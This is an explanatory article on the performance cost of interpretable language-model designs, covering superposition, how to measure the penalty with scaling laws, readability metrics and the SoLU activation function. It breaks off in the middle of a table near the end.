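# The performance cost of interpretable language model architectures

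## Why a readable language model might perform worse

An interpretable language model is designed so that people can read at least some of its inner workings directly. Standard language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can't be read this way, because training produces billions of numbers that together predict text very well, and nobody chose what any single number means. Researchers have tried to build more readable models, but these are usually somewhat worse, larger or more expensive than a standard model trained for the same purpose, a shortfall known as the capability penalty.

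It isn't obvious why a readable model should perform worse. The leading explanation concerns how standard models pack information into their neurons, so it helps to know first what a neuron is and where it sits in the model.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. Its loss is its average prediction error, so lower is better.

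The model first looks up each token in a table and finds its embedding, a list of numbers that serves as the token's starting description. From there the list becomes the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text that passes through every layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of efforts to reverse-engineer neural networks, describe the stream as a shared communication channel. Each component takes its input from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this to the stream h:

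h′ = h + Attention(h)
new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

At each token, attention computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and mixes in information from them, so the model's representation of the word "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to.

The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a grid of numbers to get a much longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function (the activation function) to each entry, and multiplies by a second grid to get back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. ReLU, the simplest common activation function, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 MLP layers.

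After the last layer, the output layer converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

The numbers in the grids are the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the values that the neurons and the stream take on a particular piece of text. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to its variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what the variables stand for, so reading a transformer starts with its activations. Neurons seem the natural place to begin because the activation function acts on each of them separately. The axes of the residual stream have no such special role, since one could rotate them, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model.

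### Neurons with more than one meaning

Some neurons have a clear meaning. For example, researchers have found neurons in image networks that detect curves or dog heads. If every neuron were like that, one could list everything the network represents by listing what each neuron detects.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Softmax Linear Units* gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Language models seem to have many such neurons. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. Only 5,203 of the neurons, under 2%, had an explanation that captured more than half of the variance in their activity.

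More recent work suggests that standard neurons are easier to interpret than they seemed, at least in groups. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together across many texts. After the article "an", one group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel. Removing the six disrupted most such predictions. The predictions stayed mostly intact when the researchers deleted all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, keeping the six and four others that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth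 of all prompts. But groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for a single layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts. That could be a limit of the search method, or most of the computation may not break down into small sets of neurons.

Some apparent polysemanticity is also an artefact of measurement. A neuron that fires for "bank" in both the lender and the riverside sense looks as if it mixes two concepts, but it may just be responding to the word, as *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) points out.

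### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for why a network mixes meanings is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and its strength is how far the activations extend along that direction. Two neurons make a two-dimensional space, which has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others.

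*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) trained very small networks on artificial data to test whether they would represent more features than they had dimensions, using overlapping directions. They did, as long as the features were sparse, meaning rarely active. For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement places their directions 120 degrees apart.

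Two neurons could represent the features "French", "dog" and "date" as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), where the two numbers are the activations of neurons 1 and 2. When several features are active, their contributions add up. The model can read a feature back by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the two products, and replacing a negative result with zero.

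| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French, read back | Dog, read back | Date, read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Date | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and dog | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| French, and dog at strength 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, each feature appears alone and is recovered perfectly, so two neurons are enough where three would otherwise be needed. But the neurons are already harder to read, because neuron 1 changes for all three features and neuron 2 for two of them. Someone who watched either neuron alone would call it polysemantic.

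Features interfere with each other when they are active together. When French and dog are both active, each is read back at half strength, and if the dog feature is weak to begin with, it vanishes. When all three features are active, their contributions cancel and the result is identical to a blank input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which works through the same geometry, notes that no method of reading could tell these two cases apart.

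The benefit of sharing neurons depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is fully on or off, independently of the others, and on with probability p. A layout without sharing gives French and dog a neuron each and always reads date as absent, so its average squared error is p. The triangle layout makes errors only when features occur together. The squared error is 0.5 when two features are on and 3 when all three are, which averages out to 1.5p² + 1.5p³. When each feature is on 1% of the time, sharing has an error about 66 times smaller. The two layouts have equal error when features are on about 46% of the time, and above that the layout without sharing has the lower error.

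Features in language seem to be sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example. Language models know about some of them, although people with such modest public profiles presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one such person would be inactive nearly all the time.

### The prediction, and some reasons to doubt it

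Elhage and colleagues conclude that if superposition is useful, forbidding it should make a network perform worse. In their toy networks, a penalty on the hidden layer's total activation easily removes superposition but raises the loss. They expected that superposition could also be removed from real models, but that performance would drop a lot. They thought a network with superposition probably performs like a considerably larger network in which every neuron has one meaning. The same group had begun to test the idea three months earlier in *Softmax Linear Units*, using the new activation function the paper is named after.

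*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) provides separate support. Language models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap looks unavoidable, and toy models with strong superposition reached lower loss than those without it. The link to real models is weaker because, as Shi and colleagues observe, the supporting measurements on trained language models cover only the output layer, not the layers in between.

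The prediction also assumes a fixed number of neurons, but computation is usually the tighter limit. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks for each token, so it can have many more neurons for about the same computation. In the extreme case where idle neurons require no computation, one could split each polysemantic neuron into several single-meaning ones without adding any. Elhage and colleagues think superposition would then probably stop being the best choice. They add that a small reduction in superposition should barely raise the loss in any model, because training settles at roughly the amount where small changes make no difference.

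It is also unclear whether superposition is what makes neurons polysemantic. If two features at right angles are rotated 45 degrees away from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Rotating the features back separates them completely. Mixing can also be an accident of training. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which random starting weights pushed several features onto the same neuron despite there being enough neurons for all of them. Separating that sort of mixture might reduce performance little or not at all. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real language model, and Barez and colleagues likewise treat superposition in large models as a hypothesis. Theory therefore gives a reason to expect a performance penalty,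 but not an estimate of its size.

### Building readability in, or adding it afterwards

Post-hoc interpretability avoids this penalty by training a standard model and then trying to explain it. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features, in the hope that each has a single meaning. This leaves the original model unchanged, so its performance stays the same.

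Built-in interpretability changes the model itself. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a design as built-in if its readable parts are steps in the model's computation, so that changing one of them directly changes the output. A sparse autoencoder is normally outside that computation, so editing its features doesn't affect the output unless someone feeds the edited version back into the model.

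The main reason to build interpretability into a model despite the performance loss is that a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model it explains. A sparse autoencoder reproduces activations only approximately, and whatever it leaves out goes unexplained. Its evaluation scores can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Methods that intervene on the model's own components, as in the experiments on "an", are more trustworthy, but Gao and colleagues argue that the findings from such methods are too fine-grained to combine easily into an account of the whole model.

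Accuracy matters most to people who want to rule something out. To claim that no feature related to deception takes part in a given behaviour, they need a complete list of the model's features. In principle, a model without superposition whose features lined up with its neurons would provide one. However, Barez and colleagues describe interpretability as a spectrum, and say that current built-in methods make a model easier to analyse without making it immediately understandable. The case for accepting worse performance in exchange for built-in interpretability also weakens as post-hoc tools improve, and Arora and colleagues present the lack of added training cost as one of their method's advantages.

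A designer who does decide to pay can impose readability at several points in the transformer:

- The activation function can make neurons compete, so that a feature does better with one neuron to itself than spread over many.
- The word vectors can be fixed sets of senses for each word, which the rest of the network may only weight and add up.
- The layer equations can follow from a stated mathematical objective, which gives each step a known purpose.
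- The hidden features can be numerous but mostly inactive, with only a few switched on for any one token.
- The weights can be almost all zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections to trace.
- The output layer can take its input from concepts that people have names for, so that each prediction breaks down into their contributions.

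## How to measure the cost and what it buys

Researchers measure how much performance an interpretable architecture loses by comparing it with a standard model, and the loss can look large or small depending on how they set up the comparison. They have to decide what the two models will have in common, how to score their predictions, and how to express the difference in a unit that other studies can use. They also have to measure how much easier the model has become to understand, so that they can judge whether the loss is worthwhile.

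### What to hold equal

Two models can match in number of parameters (weights), training data, training computation, or the computation needed to run the finished model (inference), but rarely in all four. A readable layer may need extra weights or extra steps, so matching the models on one quantity can make them differ on another.

As a rule of thumb, training a standard transformer takes C ≈ 6PD arithmetic operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

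Models trained with the same amount of computation can still perform very differently. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) compared two such models: Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, which had 70 billion and was trained on about four times as much text. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. Their architectures are nearly identical, and the models differ mainly in how that computation was split between parameters and text. A comparison based only on size could therefore wrongly credit Chinchilla's higher score to a far better architecture.

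The rule of thumb fails for some readable designs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Widening such a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both the loss and the readability, and it adds nothing to the model's size if one counts only those weights. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and inference as standard models of similar capability.

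Describing an interpretable model as "the same model plus a readable part" can be misleading too, because the readable part may hold most of the parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) inserts a layer of labelled concepts between an ordinary transformer and its output layer. When the transformer has 10 million parameters, the concept layer makes up about 89% of the total, compared with about 4% in the paper's 8-billion-parameter model. For small models, holding the transformer equal is therefore a very different comparison from holding the total parameter count equal.

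What to hold equal depends on the purpose of the comparison. A laboratory with a fixed budget for one training run should hold training computation equal. A company that expects to answer billions of queries cares more about inference cost. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that about 20 tokens per parameter is best only when the goal is the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run. A test of the superposition argument should fix the number of neurons, as the argument does.

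Comparing a single pair of models can be misleading even at equal computation, because the readable design may work best at a different size from the standard one. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best size by choosing nine training budgets and training models of many sizes at each, with more text for the smaller ones. At each budget, plotting loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is the best result for that amount of computation. Doing this for both designs allows the best readable model to be compared with the best standard one.

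### Loss, perplexity and tasks

The usual measure of performance is loss, calculated on text that the model hasn't seen. It is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.30 nats.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so that model would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A loss 0.05 nats higher means a perplexity about 5% higher, whatever the starting point. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Gopher had a perplexity of 7.75 and Chinchilla 7.16, a gap of 0.08 nats in loss.

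Losses per token are comparable only if both models cut text into tokens in the same way, because longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions. To compare models that use different tokens, researchers usually divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, as Hoffmann and colleagues did when they compared Chinchilla with other models on a large mixed collection of text. For diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one, researchers normally estimate an upper bound on the loss. Madsen and colleagues warn that the choice of estimator can change the fitted results dramatically, so they compare each readable diffusion model only with a standard diffusion model.

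Downstream tasks, such as exam questions or arithmetic, are closer than loss to what people want from a model. They can also reveal differences that average loss hides. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage et al.) compared an interpretable model with a standard one that had almost the same loss, and found that one did better on arithmetic and the other on trivia questions. Small gaps in loss can also matter a lot. Chinchilla's loss was only 0.08 nats lower than Gopher's, but it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU.

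Small models tend to score near chance on benchmark tasks. Random answers score 25% on MMLU, and the benchmark can't distinguish between two models near that level. Since most interpretable architectures exist only at small or moderate sizes, loss has to be the main measure, with task scores as a check where the models are good enough.

### From a gap in nats to a multiplier

It's hard to say whether 0.05 nats is a lot. Elhage and colleagues translate such gaps into a size multiplier, which is the size of a standard model with the same loss divided by the size of the readable model. In their illustration, a standard model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.3 and one with 2 billion has a loss of 2.1. If a readable model with 1 billion parameters also reaches 2.1, its multiplier is 2. A readable model that performs worse than a standard model of the same size has a multiplier below 1.

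With enough standard models of different sizes, one can read the answer off a curve. Otherwise one needs a scaling law, and the most widely used is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to more than 400 training runs:

L(P, D) = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β

- L∞ is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
- A/P^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. It shrinks as the model grows, at a rate set by α.
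- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. It shrinks as the number of tokens grows, at a rate set by β.

The published constants are L∞ = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.354 and 0.536, which add up to a loss of 2.58. Doubling the parameters would cut the middle term by about a fifth.

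Now suppose that a readable model with 1 billion parameters has a loss 0.05 nats higher than a standard model of the same size, trained on the same text. The equivalent standard model is the one whose size term is 0.05 larger:

406.4 / (10⁹)^0.34 = 0.354
0.354 + 0.05 = 0.404
P′ = (406.4 / 0.404)^(1/0.34) ≈ 680 million

The readable model performs like a standard model about 32% smaller, so its size multiplier is 0.68. At larger sizes, the same performance gap corresponds to a bigger reduction in equivalent size.

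This calculation needs only A and α, because L∞ and the data term are the same for both models and cancel out. That is fortunate, since the other constants have turned out to be less reliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original runs from the coloured dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and the printed constants were rounded too coarsely. Writing 0.28 instead of 0.2849 for β inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The new fit was:

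L(P, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/P^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants, the readable model is equivalent to a standard model that is 31% smaller. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on a different collection of web text, and its constants give 32%.

Errors in the measured gap matter more. If the true gap is 0.04 or 0.06 nats instead of 0.05, the multiplier becomes 0.73 or 0.63. Two training runs of the same design can easily differ by a similarly small amount, so a multiplier from a single pair of runs needs a wide margin of error.

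The formula is also much less reliable outside the range of models it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its errors in predicting the loss of larger runs from smaller ones grew as the difference in computation widened. Madsen and colleagues' fit to small models missed the loss of their 8-billion-parameter model by 0.11 nats, more than twice the gap in the example. A formula fitted to standard models close to the readable model's size is safer than one borrowed from elsewhere.

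For a compute multiplier, the standard model may change its size and its amount of text together. One replaces D in the formula with C/(6P) and looks for the size with the lowest loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) goes through the derivation. At the best size,

αA/P^α = βB/D^β

which means that 1% more parameters and 1% more text would lower the loss by the same amount. The compute multiplier is then the computation that the readable model used, divided by the least computation with which a standard model reaches the same loss.

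Suppose the readable model in the example trained on 20 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants put the best ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter. Under these constants, the standard model that reaches the same loss with the least compute has about 770 million parameters and trains on 17.7 billion tokens. It needs 32% less compute than the readable model, so the readable model's compute multiplier is about 1.5.

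That assumes both models do the same amount of computation per token, and the table shows what happens if they don't. To match the total training computation, a readable model that needs more computation per token has to train on less text, and one that needs less can train on more. The last two columns use that adjusted amount of text and assume the readable model benefits from text at the same rate as a standard one.

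| Readable model's computation per token | Gap at equal parameters and data (nats) | Gap at equal training computation (nats) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the standard model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 times as much | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| Half as much | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.8 |

All three models look equally good when compared at equal parameters and data. At equal computation, the second has more than twice the penalty of the first, and the third beats the standard model. The third could be a mixture-of-experts model, where most blocks are inactive.

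### How to score readability

Loss has an agreed definition, but Gao, Meng and colleagues, in their survey of built-in interpretability, find no widely accepted measure of readability. They add that common stand-ins such as sparsity don't reliably reflect whether a person can understand the model. In practice, researchers measure readability by asking people or another language model, counting the parts involved in a behaviour, or checking the model's features against a list of labels.

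The most direct method is to have people judge neurons. Elhage and colleagues gave each rater about 20 passages in which a neuron was strongly active, with the activations highlighted. The rater had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. Raters saw neurons from readable and standard models in random order, without knowing which type of model each came from. This blinding was important because the raters had co-written the paper.

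Blinding doesn't give raters a common standard, though. One rater accepted about 20% of the standard model's neurons, while the other two accepted about 40%. The method also can't detect when a rule is too broad. If a neuron responds to some musical phrases and ignores the rest, a rater who sees only the passages where it is active will still write down "music". Rating is also slow. The experiment used 60 neurons per model, so a measured share of 35% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Rating every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B at the experiment's pace would take at least 7,600 hours.

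Automated scoring gets around the labour by using language models as raters. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. An explaining model reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. A simulating model gets the explanation and the plain text, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token.
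3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, averaged over many neurons.

A low score can mean that the neuron has no clear meaning or that the explaining model missed its meaning. A high score shows that someone can predict when the neuron is active, but not that they know what it does to the output. The choice of passages alone can determine which approach looks most readable. Bai and Ma scored features on a mixture of random and strongly activating passages, on random passages only, and on much shorter passages, which favour features that are rarely active. They compared their own readable model, CRATE, with the neurons of GPT-2-style models and with sparse autoencoder features from those models. On the long passages, the autoencoder features did no better than the plain neurons and worse than CRATE. On the short passages, the autoencoder features beat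 both.

Neither kind of rating covers how neurons work together. To measure that, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues use the size of circuits. They wrote 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning procedure removes as much of the model as it can while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. It removes a neuron by freezing it at its average value. The score is the average number of connections that remain per task, and lower is better.

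Circuit size depends on what the model computes, so a plausible story about a neuron can't improve the score. But a person may not understand a small circuit, and the researchers call size only a proxy. They worked out three circuits by hand, which took about a day each even though they had picked ones that looked simple. They also caution that freezing parts of the model at their average value is an imperfect test of what those parts contribute. The score covers only the chosen tasks, and some neurons with one clear role in a circuit also responded to other things in ordinary code.

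If a model has a layer of named concepts, one can instead check whether each concept lives up to its name. Madsen and colleagues have four measures of this kind. One tests whether the model detects the labelled concepts in new text. Another takes the tokens that each concept most strongly promotes and asks a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well they fit the label. A third tests whether the labelled concepts and a second set, which the model learns without labels, carry separate information. The last measures how much of each prediction passes through the concept layer:

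concept contribution = (|labelled| + |unlabelled|) / (|labelled| + |unlabelled| + |remainder|)

Each term is the size of that part's contribution to a token's score. Unlabelled concepts raise the model's result on this measure, so a model could score close to 1 while hardly using the concepts that people have names for. The labels also come from an automated pipeline, so a good match shows agreement with that pipeline's categories. The biggest limitation for judging the performance trade-off is that these measures need a concept layer, which standard models lack. They can show whether readability improves from one concept model to the next, but they can't compare a concept model with a standard one.

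### What the cost buys

A reported performance penalty means little without a measure of the gain in interpretability. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could replace any neural network with a linear regression, which is very easy to read and would presumably predict text very badly. Conversely, a design with no penalty is useless if its neurons are no clearer than before. A penalty equivalent to losing 30% of the model's size becomes informative only when paired with a result such as circuits a tenth as large.

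Gao, Rajaram and colleagues compare capability and interpretability by plotting each model's loss against its average circuit size. Lower is better on both. The capability-interpretability frontier is the line through the models with the lowest loss at each circuit size. Setting more of the weights to zero moves a model along the frontier, towards smaller circuits and higher loss. Increasing the total number of weights moves the whole frontier, so that a lower loss is possible at the same circuit size.

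If a new design falls behind the frontier, an existing model is better on either loss or readability and no worse on the other. If it falls on the frontier, it offers another combination of the two without improving the tradeoff. Only a design that moves the frontier improves the tradeoff. The frontier also lets us compare readability at equal loss, which is a fairer way to measure the benefit. At equal loss, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller in their sparse models than in standard ones.

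The plot doesn't show computation. The larger sparse models that move the line also need more computation to train, so two frontiers are comparable only if their models had similar budgets. Longer training also affects interpretability, though not always in the same direction. Training sparse models on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Bai and Ma found that between the halfway point and the end of CRATE's training, its loss fell from 2.38 to 2.29 and its automated readability score rose slightly, from 6.6 to 6.8. They were checking whether CRATE was readable merely because it performed worse than GPT-2. The result counts against that explanation but doesn't settle the matter, since the two versions differ only in how long they trained.

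### Common errors

The most common way to get the penalty wrong is to compare against a weak baseline. Training details unrelated to architecture can have large effects. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law implied that the best model size grows roughly as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues later found about C^0.5. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) traced the disagreement to three such details: the computation in the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and whether the optimizer settings suited each model's size. Training also normally lowers the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) on a schedule, and Hoffmann and colleagues found clearly worse results when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. A baseline taken from the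 middle of a long run is therefore weaker than one trained to stop there, which makes the readable model look better than it should.

The bias can also go against the readable model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that sparser models need higher learning rates, so a readable model that copies the baseline's settings may be at a disadvantage. A fair test puts similar effort into tuning both models and compares their best runs. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) similarly keeps only the lowest-loss run for each combination of size and data when fitting the scaling formula. Elhage and colleagues tuned neither model, but their baseline used settings from earlier work on standard models, so any bias probably counted against the readable design.

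Unequal parameter counts are easy to miss when two models have the same number of layers and width. The largest CRATE model has 81.2 million parameters, while the GPT-2 model with the same layout has 123.6 million. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, that size difference alone would raise CRATE's loss by about 0.11 nats. Bai and Ma also compared CRATE's readability with that of a smaller GPT-2 model with 81.1 million parameters, and CRATE still scored higher. That comparison nearly matched the parameter counts, but the smaller GPT-2 model had 6 layers instead of 12 and was trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 160 billion.

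When an interpretable model is compared with models trained on other data, the performance gap reflects every difference between the projects, not only the interpretable design. Madsen and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of outside models that used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. This comparison is useful to someone choosing among finished models, but it can't separate the performance lost to the concept layer from the effects of less computation, different text and a diffusion design. Their experiments with smaller models isolate that loss better because all the models share the same data and training method, although the concept models had somewhat larger computation budgets.

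The last error is to measure the benefit with a readability score based only on strong activations, which can make a neuron seem much clearer than it is. Suppose that out of every 10,000 tokens, a neuron has an activation of 10 on one French word and an activation of 1 on 100 unrelated tokens. A rater who sees only the strongest examples will see only French and mark the neuron as readable, but about 91% of its total activation is unrelated to French. Elhage and colleagues later added a warning about this to their paper. They had hoped that neurons with one meaning when strongly active would mostly have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt it, especially for designs that aim to make strong activations clear. Such a design can improve its score by moving the other meanings into weak activations, which the raters don't see.

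## Activation functions that discourage mixed-meaning neurons

The activation function in an MLP layer treats each neuron as a separate unit, so changing it is a natural way to influence what neurons represent. A designer can do this without changing the rest of the transformer. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic took this approach with the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which they tested in models with up to 50 billion parameters.

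### How SoLU works

Many transformers at the time used an activation function called GELU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with x, so large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones shrink to nearly nothing. Each neuron's output depends only on its own input. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with the softmax, which transformers already use to turn scores into probabilities:

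SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)
softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

The softmax gives each of the layer's n neurons a share, and the shares add up to 1. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its share. Because exponentials grow so quickly, the neurons with the largest inputs get nearly all of the total share, and the other neurons' values shrink. The paper illustrates this with three small vectors, and the table gives the exact values and how much of each vector's length remains.

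| Input | Shares | Output | Length kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | 46% |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 95% |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 25% |

Elhage and colleagues round the first two outputs to (2, 0, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 0). In the first row, the two strong neurons suppress the two weak ones almost completely. In the second, a feature with its own neuron keeps almost all its strength. In the third, a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of its strength. A weaker input doesn't explain this loss, because (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length as (4, 0, 0, 0) and still loses three quarters of its strength.

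The activation function therefore encourages features to align with single neurons during training. This effect is much stronger in a layer of realistic size. In a layer of 4,096 neurons where all the other inputs are zero, an input of 4 would keep only about 1% of its value, while an input of 12 would keep about 98%.

### What it cost, and the repair

In preliminary experiments, SoLU on its own made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like standard models 30–50% smaller. Larger models lost more performance than small ones. Elhage and colleagues note that the superposition hypothesis predicts a loss in performance.

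There was also a duller explanation. SoLU makes many activations very small, and networks can train badly when their activations are on the wrong scale. The researchers therefore added a LayerNorm, a standard rescaling step, directly after SoLU. It subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each entry and divides by the standard deviation, so every list comes out with the same spread:

f(x) = LayerNorm(SoLU(x))

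With this addition the penalty disappeared. The researchers trained pairs of models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, each pair about four times as large as the last, with the same settings for both designs. The SoLU models' size multipliers all fell between 0.95 and 1.05, with a multiplier of 1.01 at 50 billion parameters. The loss usually differed by no more than about 0.01 nats, out of a total of 1.6 to 3. SoLU seemed to do slightly better as models grew, but the researchers think this was probably noise. Training slowed by less than 1%.

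On seven sets of downstream tasks, SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and standard models better at trivia questions. Most of the other results were similar, with no trend in either direction.

Elhage and colleagues cared about this result because they doubted that companies would accept a worse model just because it was easier to interpret. The largest models already cost millions of dollars to train, and a design with a substantial penalty would require millions more to reach the same performance. SoLU has not become popular, even though its penalty is negligible. The 2026 review *Understanding Large Language Models* describes SoLU transformers as uncommon and counts that as a limitation of the explanation methods that depend on them.

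### What the raters found

Elhage and colleagues tested whether the neurons had become clearer by comparing five pairs of models, with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They drew 60 neurons at random from each model, 600 in all. Blinded raters had one or two minutes to find a single rule for each neuron.

In the models with up to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 35% of the standard neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons. Pooled over the four sizes, the difference is 25 percentage points with a margin of error of about 9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers the shares were 33% and 42%, or 20 and 25 of the 60 neurons from each model. The margin of error on that difference is about 17 points, so the data for the largest model are compatible with a moderate gain or with none.

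The 40-layer model, which had 12 billion parameters, still showed a strong gain, and the researchers don't know why the benefit shrank in the 64-layer model. Neurons in larger models may represent subtler concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, and the 64-layer model's neurons did seem more sophisticated to the researchers. If that is the reason, the neurons are still readable and the test is too short. Alternatively, something about training very deep models may weaken SoLU's effect.

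Some of the improvement came from the extra LayerNorm. In a 16-layer model with that LayerNorm but no SoLU, the share of readable neurons was about halfway between those of the standard and SoLU models. That result is based on a single set of 60 neurons.

The researchers had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layers of standard models, but they found many early neurons in the SoLU models easy to understand. One responds to the word "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none of them responds to the English word. A neuron in a middle layer responds to numbers only when they are counts of people.

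The best-supported case comes from a one-layer model, where a neuron's only effect is to raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens, and researchers can read that effect from the weights. One neuron responds to base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. Its weights raise the scores of tokens with random mixed-case letters and lower those of common English words. The neuron's effect therefore matches the text it responds to, which is much better evidence than highlighted passages.

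OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* also reported that training models with different activation functions improved the scores of automatically written explanations. The evidence that activation functions affect readability therefore doesn't come only from Anthropic's raters.

### How small activations get their influence back

LayerNorm removes differences in overall size, so a list of activations and the same list divided by ten become identical. SoLU works by shrinking features that are spread across many neurons, so LayerNorm can undo much of its effect.

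Suppose a layer has four neurons. Feature A is represented by the first neuron alone, and feature B is spread over the second and third. The table shows what happens to each feature in both steps, leaving out LayerNorm's learned adjustments.

| Active features | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
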